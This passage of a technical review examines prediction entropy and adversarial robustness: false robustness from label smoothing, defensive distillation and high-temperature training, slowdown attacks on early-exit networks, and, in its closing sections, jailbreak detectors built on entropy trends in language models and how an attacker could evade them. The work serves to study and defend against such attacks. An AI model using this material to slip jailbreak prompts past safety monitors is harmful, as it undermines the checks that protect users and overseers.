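The second term is the usual loss, which always falls as the gaps grow, while the first term rises, so training settles where the two balance. If all the gaps are equal, each is then ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α). For ten classes, the gap is 4.51 when α = 0.1 and 0.75 when α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, the entropy is about 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30.

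Early results with label smoothing were encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that it improved robustness to several attacks, including CW. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) found that a smoothing strength of just 0.01 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a one-step attack from 6.1% to 38.3%. The gains under PGD were much more gradual, and the paper also cites an ImageNet result in which slight smoothing lowered robustness by about 1%.

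Fu and colleagues then tried stronger attacks. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the value that gave the highest accuracy under PGD, and compared it with two adversarially trained models. The MultiTargeted attack targets a different wrong class at each restart. ODI restarts from 20 starting points chosen to make the logits as varied as possible.

| Attack | Label smoothing (%) | PGD-AT (%) | TRADES (%) |
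|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| PGD-20 | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
| APGD | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| ODI | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

Label smoothing looks like the best defence against PGD-20 but gives almost no protection against ODI. An attacker does not need access to the smoothed model. PGD images made for an ordinary network lowered the smoothed model's accuracy to 8.15%, while the PGD-AT model still classified 85.15% of such images correctly.

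In the weaker tests, a one-step attack reduced the smoothed model's accuracy to 67.17%, lower than 20 steps of PGD did, which was a warning that PGD was weak. PGD was almost as weak when the usual loss was replaced with one based on the difference between logits, leaving accuracy at 74.10%, so an overly flat loss is not the only problem. Larger steps and different starting points made the attacks work. Fu and colleagues conclude that PGD gets stuck at points that are not adversarial, but say they have not found out why smoothing causes this.

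Less certain targets can still be useful within adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a loss that takes part of its target from a second network, the teacher:

(1 − λ) L + λ KL

The KL term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the teacher's when both sets of logits are divided by a temperature T. The paper says that smoothed labels improve adversarial training and reduce robust overfitting, in which robustness to attacks on new images falls as training continues, but that there is no unified explanation for these effects. A teacher's probabilities show which classes resemble each other, so the benefit need not come from higher entropy.

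Other results depend on which labels are smoothed and how. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) smoothed only the labels of additional images that a classifier had labelled. This reduced robustness, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing. In *DeepTrust* (2025), which deals with Android malware, the smoothed labels mix the true label with another classifier's prediction. Giving that prediction a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved robustness to attacks on a program's features, but high weights reduced it. None of these results shows a consistent relationship between entropy and robustness.

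### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of false robustness from near-certain predictions is defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to make attacks less effective. The method trains two networks and uses only the second:

1. Train the first network with its logits divided by a high temperature T.
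2. Use that network's probabilities, instead of the true labels, to train the second one at the same temperature.
3. Set the temperature of the second network back to 1 at test time.

The first two steps soften the training probabilities, but the third makes the final predictions extremely certain. Because the logits are divided by T, the network has to learn large ones to make confident predictions. Once the division stops, the softmax receives those large logits at full size.

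Suppose there are two classes, T is 20 and the network learns a margin of 70. During training, the softmax receives a margin of 70/20 = 3.5, which gives the leading class a probability of 0.971 and an entropy of 0.13. At test time, the softmax receives the full margin of 70, and the other class's probability is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. If the prediction is correct, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the margin is as small as this probability, so it nearly vanishes. The perturbation needed to change the prediction stays the same, as with any rescaling of the logits.

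Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation reduced an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They also found that it reduced the gradients used in the attack by a factor of 10³⁰. They took the smaller gradients to explain the network's robustness, but small gradients could equally make a gradient-based attack fail on a network that was not robust. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the one-step fast gradient sign method. That attack also uses the gradient, so its failure does not show which explanation is correct.

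Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, got around the defence by shrinking the logits before the softmax and making two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network predict a wrong class of their choice for 96.4% of MNIST digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In the example above, dividing the margin by 20 would restore a gradient of about 0.03.

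In their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner introduced three attacks, including the logit-based CW attack, that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. They also showed that high-confidence adversarial examples can transfer to a distilled network. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a later revision of distillation intended to avoid hidden gradients.

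Defensive distillation shows that very low entropy can coincide with a sharp fall in attack success without a real gain in robustness. The comparison with the DEQ procedure is only partial, as it was for the anti-adversary defence, because updating the image based on its prediction entropy can change the predicted class.

### High temperatures without distillation

The same problem appears in work with a simpler training method. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained a single network at a high temperature and tested and attacked it at temperature 1. They obtained the following results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 and no adversarial training.

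| Training temperature | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

An accuracy of 94.29% under PGD would be far higher than that of any adversarially trained model in this literature. However, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are not robust to targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class. They also observe that PGD barely changes the logits of the high-temperature networks. This would be expected if the attack had almost no gradient to follow.

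The CW results do not establish a smaller gain either. PGD had already fooled the ordinary network on every image, so its 19.19% accuracy under CW shows that this version of the attack was weak. The 37.32% could also be mostly due to the attack's weakness.

Attacking at a temperature of 1 weakens the gradients when a network has very large logits, as in the distillation example, although Xuan and colleagues argue that it avoids this problem. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that an attacker should instead divide the logits by the training temperature. Xuan and colleagues did not test this attack.

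They also applied temperature to adversarial training, but only to the loss on clean images:

L(F(x)/τ, y) + L(F(x′), y)

Here F(x) gives the logits and τ is the temperature. Raising τ from 1 to 70 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.63% to 49.16% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.67% to 84.28%. Entropy may explain little of this change, because dividing the logits by 70 also divides the gradient of the clean loss by 70, so training concentrates on the perturbed images. Giving the clean loss a smaller weight, without changing its temperature, would separate the two effects. The results also need testing against an attack stronger than PGD-20.

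Training can also produce near-certain predictions when no defence is intended. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two-class networks for voting data whose outputs after training were often exactly 1 and 0. Rounding then reduced the gradient used by attacks to zero, and a modified loss based on differences between logits fixed this.

Label smoothing and high-temperature training change entropy in opposite directions, yet both produce high accuracy under PGD that disappears under other attacks. Ordinary PGD is a poor test of any training method that changes entropy.

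### An entropy term in the training loss

Distillation and high temperatures lower entropy indirectly, by encouraging large logits. A more direct method would reverse the sign of the confidence penalty and minimise L + βH. The two terms push the logits in the same direction when the prediction is correct and confident, but in conflicting directions when it is wrong. For the earlier probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, with the second class correct, a unit gradient step on the usual loss lowers the first logit by 0.90, while a unit step to reduce entropy raises it by about 0.26. With β = 1, the entropy term would therefore cancel more than a quarter of the correction to that logit.

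Enlarging all the logits would also satisfy this term, so a fair experiment would fix the logit scale, train otherwise identical models with different values of β, and test them with AutoAttack and an attack adapted to the model. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) studies perturbations that each work on many images. For future work, it proposes a related experiment that would use low-entropy samples in adversarial training to see whether they improve performance or help against other attacks.

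### The confidence of adversarially trained models

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking, with models of the same architectures trained without adversarial training or extra data. The robust models were generally less confident, even on clean images. This is the opposite of what one would expect if low entropy made networks robust.

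Grabinski and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the predicted class, not as entropy, but large differences in this probability imply differences in entropy. With ten classes, the entropy is at most 0.08 nats when the top probability is 0.99, and at least 0.61 nats when it is 0.70.

Low entropy is therefore neither necessary for robustness nor useful for comparing the robustness of different models. But the comparison does not show that high entropy causes robustness, because adversarial training changes many things at once. It may reduce confidence because many training images remain hard to classify after an attack. For example, if a model gets 70% of a group of similar images right, it minimises its average loss by giving its answer a probability of about 0.70 rather than 0.99. Lowering entropy could still help a model that adversarial training has already made robust,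 which is the case the 2023 proposal concerns.

The exceptions show how strongly a network's design affects its confidence. Two architectures were much less confident than the others, both with and without adversarial training. One normalises its features and final weights, and the other combines three networks. Changes to the activation functions or to the pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, also affected confidence. Two robust models with such changes were confident when correct and much less confident when wrong. This suggests that a robust model can benefit from greater certainty on some predictions but not on others. A procedure that lowers the entropy of every prediction cannot make that distinction.

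Under PGD, the ordinary models were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. This fits the earlier two-class rule that an attack going far past the class boundary lowers entropy. The robust models' confidence could help identify errors caused by PGD. Under the Square attack, however, the ordinary models' confidence was almost as useful for identifying errors as the robust models'. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarial training fits models to the kind of attack used in training. The 2023 comparison of clean and attacked entropies used PGD on models trained against PGD, so the difference it found may be smaller under other attacks.

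## Entropy across depth as a signal to stop or to flag an attack

Engineers use the entropy of intermediate predictions to save computation, by letting a network stop once its provisional answer is certain enough. Researchers have also begun trying to detect harmful prompts from the entropies inside language models. Neither use involves DEQs, but both depend on how informative entropy is before a computation finishes, and attackers have already tested one of them.

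### Stopping when entropy is low

In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) attached extra classification heads to three standard image networks and trained all the heads together. As in Hu and colleagues' multi-exit networks, an image leaves at the first exit whose prediction entropy is low enough. Each exit has its own threshold, and the last layer classifies any image that meets none of them.

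The table shows the settings that Teerapittayanon and colleagues chose as the best compromise between speed and accuracy. The LeNet classifies MNIST digits, and the other two networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Entropy thresholds | Images leaving at each exit (%) | Accuracy without and with early exits (%) | Speed-up on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.025 | 94.3, 5.6 | 99.20, 99.25 | 5.4 |
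| AlexNet | 0.0001, 0.05 | 65.6, 25.2, 9.2 | 78.38, 79.19 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.3, 0.2 | 41.5, 13.8, 44.7 | 80.70, 79.17 | 1.9 |

On ordinary images, low entropy at an early exit is a good enough sign of a correct answer that stopping there saves a lot of time. But the thresholds at the first exit differ by a factor of 3,000. An entropy below 0.0001 requires the leading class to have a probability above 0.99999, while an entropy below 0.3 requires only about 0.91. Each exit in each network needs its own calibrated threshold, because entropy depends on how its head scales the logits.

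The rule also doesn't test for stability. The layers have different weights and no fixed point to approach, so low entropy means only that this head's prediction is confident.

### Attacks that change when a network stops

In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker who alters the image can affect when a network stops. Some of their networks, called MSDNets, stop when entropy is low, and others stop when the top class's probability is high. Their efficacy score measures how early a network stops. It is close to 1 if the network stops very early on most images and 0 if it never stops early. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

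Attacks designed to cause misclassification usually did not delay the exit. Hu and colleagues' average attack, a form of PGD that targets all exits together, lowered a VGG-16 network's accuracy from 89% to 10% but raised its efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. In a ResNet-56, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% and efficacy rose from 0.52 to 0.82. The attacked images exited earlier than the clean ones because the early heads assigned high confidence to wrong classes.

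This is the opposite of the pattern in the 2023 DEQs, whose intermediate predictions stayed uncertain under attack. The difference fits the two-class rule, since these networks had no adversarial training. A monitor that flags high intermediate entropy would miss many of these attacks.

To delay the exit, Hong and colleagues changed the attacker's objective. Their attack, DeepSloth, looks for a perturbation δ that solves

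minimise Σ L(h_i(x + δ), u)

where h_i is the prediction at early exit i, L is the usual classification loss and u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The loss is lowest when every early prediction is uniform. A uniform prediction has the highest possible entropy and the lowest possible top probability, so the same attack works against both stopping rules.

| Network | Stopping rule | Clean efficacy | Clean accuracy (%) | Efficacy under DeepSloth | Accuracy under DeepSloth (%) |
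|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | entropy | 0.89 | 85 | 0.06 | 17 |
| VGG-16 | top probability | 0.77 | 88 | 0.01 | 13 |
| MobileNet | top probability | 0.83 | 87 | 0.01 | 12 |

DeepSloth also lowered accuracy, although it isn't designed to cause mistakes. Hong and colleagues then skewed the target distribution slightly towards either the correct class or a wrong one. The VGG-16 network kept 81% accuracy at an efficacy of 0.02 when the target favoured the correct class, but had 4% accuracy at an efficacy of 0.01 when it favoured a wrong one. In both cases, nearly every early prediction was too uncertain to trigger an exit. An attacker can therefore control intermediate uncertainty and final correctness separately, at least in a network without adversarial training.

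Creating a DeepSloth perturbation takes more computation than it wastes, so the attack matters most where delay is harmful. Hong and colleagues considered a network that runs its first part on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the cloud, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds. Attackers also don't need full access to the target network, since perturbations made for the MSDNet lowered the VGG-16 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63.

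Adversarial training helped only partly. A VGG-16 network trained against ordinary PGD had an efficacy of 0.33 under DeepSloth, compared with 0.01 without it. Its efficacy on clean images fell from 0.77 to 0.61, as one would expect if robust models are generally less confident. Training on DeepSloth images instead gave efficacies of 0.74 on clean images and 0.44 under DeepSloth, but accuracy under the PGD attack on all exits was only 14%, compared with 35% for a network trained against that attack.

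Language models with early exits have the same weakness. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) introduces WAFFLE, an attack that changes text to move early predictions towards the uniform distribution. It slowed three exit mechanisms on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and texts altered to attack one model or mechanism also slowed others. Existing text attacks, which aim to cause misclassification, had not caused significant slowdowns. The defended models saved less computation or lost a lot of accuracy.

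Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs skip the early exits unusually often. This could catch slowdown attacks, but it would be poor at detecting misclassification attacks, because the PGD results show that those can make the network stop sooner.

### Stopping when the prediction stops changing

Some recent language models are also iterative, repeating a block of layers before choosing the next word. Two examples are Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, and Ouro, which has a version with 1.4 billion. In the experiments below, Huginn repeats its block 32 times and Ouro four times. Both can stop earlier, but neither uses a prediction entropy threshold to decide when.

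Huginn's rule compares successive predictions and stops when they are nearly the same. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at two steps in a row. Huginn's rule would stop, but an entropy rule, which stops only when entropy is low, would continue because the entropy is 1.08 both times. If instead one word has a probability of 0.98 at the first step and a different word has 0.98 at the second, the entropy is about 0.1 each time. The entropy rule would have stopped at the first step, while Huginn's would continue past the second.

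A rule based on change is closer to a test of stability. It can detect that a computation has settled on an uncertain answer, which entropy alone cannot. But a small change doesn't guarantee that the state is near its fixed point. For example, the contraction f(z) = 0.99z + 0.02 has the fixed point 2, but its first step from 0 moves the state by only 0.02. A rule that stops when the state moves by less than 0.05 would stop after that step, still 1.98 away from the fixed point.

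The slowdown results don't automatically apply to Huginn's rule either. To delay the exit, an attacker would have to keep the prediction changing between iterations. Even a uniform prediction would trigger the exit if it stayed uniform.

Ouro learns when to stop through a small additional component, the exit gate, which assigns a probability to stopping at each step. The training objective includes the entropy of these probabilities. If the probabilities of stopping at the four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their entropy is 1.28, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Training rewards high entropy, which discourages the gate from always choosing the same step. This entropy does not measure uncertainty about the next word, which the model could predict with near certainty at every step, so its use in training does not test the 2023 proposal.

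### Answers that settle before their scores do

A model's answer can stop changing long before the computation behind it converges. Luo and Yu studied this in Huginn and Ouro by scoring the possible answers to multiple-choice questions after each repetition. They asked why the leading answer often stays in the lead when its margin is too small for the guarantee described earlier to apply.

Suppose answers A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 at an intermediate step, and that the rest of the computation changes them by −2, −2.5, −0.7 and −2.2. A starts with a lead of 1 and ends with a lead of 0.7 over C. Whether a test could have guaranteed this result depends on how much it takes into account:

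1. The largest change in any single score is 2.5. Two scores that each moved this far in opposite directions could change a lead by 5, so this test provides no guarantee.
2. All four scores fell, and a shift that they share cannot change the order. The largest change in the difference between any two scores is 1.8, which is still more than A's lead.
3. Only changes that favour a rival over A can hurt A. The largest is C's gain of 1.3, which is also too big.
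4. C started 2 points behind A, so a gain of 1.3 was not enough to overtake it. B started only 1 point behind, but lost ground. Once each rival's gain is compared with its own gap, A is certain to win.

The entropy in this example rises from 0.95 to 1.03 even though the answer never changes, so running more iterations in the hope of reaching low entropy would not have improved the answer.

Luo and Yu applied these tests to 32 science questions from ARC-Challenge and 32 questions on many subjects from MMLU. Accounting for the direction of the changes (the third step in the example) brought the guarantee forward by 9.8% to 22.1% of the total depth. Matching each rival with its own gap brought it forward by a further 10.9% to 12.7%. Together, these two improvements make up the 22.5% to 34.4% reported earlier.

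Most of this gain is unavailable to a model that is still running, because the tests use the final scores. In an earlier experiment, Luo and Yu tried to predict from Huginn's first steps when it was safe to stop. With a target of at most 2.5% changed answers, a rule based on raw score changes saved 21.7% of the computation. Removing the shared shift in the mathematically optimal way saved 23.0%, which was no better in practice than the 23.9% saved by simply subtracting the average change.

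A settled answer can also be wrong. In a separate test on 128 MMLU questions, Huginn's answer after 16 of its 32 steps matched its final answer 108 times, but only 40 of those 108 answers were correct. From the fourth step to the last, 24 wrong answers became right, 7 right answers became wrong, and 30 wrong answers changed to a different wrong one. Running more steps therefore helped early on, but after step 16 the model mostly repeated its wrong answers.

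Huginn's updates also don't seem especially likely to keep the leading answer in front. Luo and Yu calculated how often it would stay in front if each update's four changes were randomly reassigned among the answers. On MMLU, it would have done so in 82.3% of cases, compared with 78.1% for the real updates. The difference was in the same direction on ARC-Challenge, but the results for Ouro were inconclusive.

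Luo and Yu did not test any attacks. Their margins measure whether the model's later steps will change an answer, whereas an attacker changes the input and so affects every step. An answer that settles early might be harder to attack, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

### The depth at which entropy collapses

Most language models have different weights in each layer instead of repeating one block, but every layer produces a state of the same length. The matrix that turns the last state into scores for the next word therefore fits the earlier states too. The logit lens, which the writer Nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the matrix to those earlier states.

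A vague result may reflect a poor fit between the state and the matrix instead of real uncertainty, as with a prediction read from an early DEQ state. Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens to reduce this problem. It learns a separate correction for each layer and applies it before the matrix.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) uses the logit lens to measure how deep into a model the uncertainty lasts. The collapse depth of a token (a word or part of a word) is the first tested layer at which the entropy is at most 0.25 nats, or the last layer if the entropy never falls that low. A solution's collapse depth is the average over its tokens, divided by the number of layers. For example, if three tokens in a 28-layer model collapse at layers 12, 20 and 28, their average depth is 20 and the solution's collapse depth is 20/28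 ≈ 0.71.

Meng and colleagues found that entropy collapsed later in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, which suggests that lasting uncertainty is not generally a bad sign. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and grouped the solutions by collapse depth. Accuracy was 17% in the group with the earliest collapse and 41% in the group with the latest. Entropy also collapsed later in models trained further with reinforcement learning than in the models they started from.

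Collapse depth is only weakly related to whether any single solution is correct. A randomly chosen correct solution had a greater collapse depth than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time (an AUC of about 0.6), where chance is 50%. The grouped accuracies also mix solutions to different problems, so some of the difference could come from the problems themselves. Choosing among candidate solutions mainly by collapse depth gave 63.2% accuracy on the 500 problems, compared with 68.4% for choosing the solution that the model considered most likely.

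Collapse depth was more useful as a tiebreaker. Meng and colleagues used a sampling method that repeatedly proposes changes to a solution and tends to keep the more likely version. When they gave a small advantage to solutions with later collapse, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.7% on the same problems, and from 57.4% to 61.9% on a harder set. It rose in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of about 4 points. Selecting solutions by the entropy of the last layer alone gave much smaller gains over selecting by likelihood.

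These results are compatible with the DEQ measurements, but they show that high intermediate entropy can mean different things in different tasks. In the DEQs it was more common for attacked images, while in these reasoning models it was slightly more common in correct solutions. Meng and colleagues did not test attacks, so we don't know whether late collapse makes an answer easier or harder to disrupt.

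### Looking for harmful prompts in entropy trends

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model break its safety rules. Unlike a perturbed image, it doesn't have to stay close to any harmless input, so a detector has to find a property that harmful prompts share. Belrose and colleagues had already tried this kind of approach in their 2023 paper, which tested whether the sequence of predictions across layers could identify anomalous inputs.

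In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for such a property in the entropy of next-token predictions. They ran prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b and applied the logit lens at eight layers of each model, from the first to the last. This gives one entropy value per token position at each layer.

They compared averages of these values with trends over the prompt. For example, entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3 at four successive tokens have the same average as 3, 4.5, 4 and 5, but the first sequence mostly falls and the second mostly rises. Kendall's τ, the rank correlation introduced earlier for margins, can be computed between entropy and token position, which gives −0.67 for the first sequence and 0.67 for the second. A simpler score, monotonicity, is the fraction of token-to-token steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts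 in that model. If that direction is down, the two sequences score 2/3 and 1/3.

Nikolenko and colleagues paired each of three sets of harmful prompts with each of two sets of ordinary harmless ones. They evaluated each score by its AUROC (the AUC above), which here is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

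| Score | Model | First layer | About 69% of the depth | Last tested layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Llama | 0.577 | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| Monotonicity | Qwen3 | 0.750 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Monotonicity | Gemma | 0.545 | 0.759 | 0.656 |
| Kendall's τ | Llama | 0.593 | 0.798 | 0.724 |
| Kendall's τ | Qwen3 | 0.666 | 0.752 | 0.749 |
| Kendall's τ | Gemma | 0.683 | 0.796 | 0.553 |
| Average entropy | Llama | 0.595 | 0.663 | 0.912 |
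| Average entropy | Qwen3 | 0.676 | 0.861 | 0.919 |
| Average entropy | Gemma | 0.589 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful information is in the entropy trend rather than the average, and mainly in the middle layers. The results at 69% of the depth support this. At the last layer, however, average entropy scores 0.912 for Llama and 0.919 for Qwen3, only slightly below the best trend scores. The concentration in the middle layers is also less clear than it appears from the three columns, because Llama's monotonicity score is already 0.931 at layer 4 of 32 and stays between 0.926 and 0.947 up to layer 26.

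The table probably overstates how well the weaker scores perform. None of the values in the full layer-by-layer results is below 0.5, which suggests that Nikolenko and colleagues read each score in whichever direction worked better. With one direction fixed for the whole model, Kendall's τ at Gemma's last layer scored 0.458, slightly worse than chance.

The entropy of harmful prompts tends to fall along the prompt in Llama and Qwen3 but rise in Gemma. A detector therefore needs labelled examples to establish the direction for each model, and Nikolenko and colleagues warn that further training could change it. If rising or falling entropy were a general sign of an attack or of unstable processing, we would expect the same direction in all three models.

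Some of the separation may come from differences in prompt length, topic and wording between the collections. The highest entropy anywhere in the prompt already had an AUROC of 0.930 at Llama's first layer, before the model had done much processing. Longer prompts have more positions where entropy could be high, and prompts on different topics use different words. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that entropy depends on prompt length and wording, and leave comparisons with detectors based on length, vocabulary or topic to future work.

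### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A harder test used harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in subject and style. The average monotonicity AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.348 for Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 for Qwen3, and from 0.759 to 0.436 for Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups and conclude that the score responds to how a prompt is composed, not to whether it is harmful.

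But overlap alone would only lower the AUROC to 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts showed the "harmful" trend more strongly than the harmful prompts did. The lowest AUROC was 0.090, for Llama with the harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT collection. A filter using this score would block most of those harmless prompts before most of the harmful ones.

Nikolenko and colleagues also did not check whether any prompt got a harmful answer. "Harmful" describes the request, so a prompt that the model would refuse counts the same as one that would get a harmful answer. The AUROC values therefore don't measure how vulnerable a model is to a prompt. A test of vulnerability would compare prompts that succeed with similar ones that fail, ideally in models trained to refuse, which Nikolenko and colleagues also leave to future work.

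They did not test prompts designed to evade the detector either. Slowdown attacks on multi-exit networks show that an attacker can push intermediate entropies towards a chosen pattern for image inputs and, with more restrictions, for text. Someone who knows the layer and the score could try to manipulate the trend in the same way.

The trend also runs along the tokens of a prompt at a fixed layer, while the 2023 proposal concerns how the entropy of one prediction changes as the computation proceeds. A falling trend in Llama means the model becomes more certain of the next token later in the prompt, which can happen simply because it has more context. The trend doesn't show whether the state at any one position is converging. Testing that would require recording the entropy at each position after every repetition in a recurrent-depth model such as Huginn.
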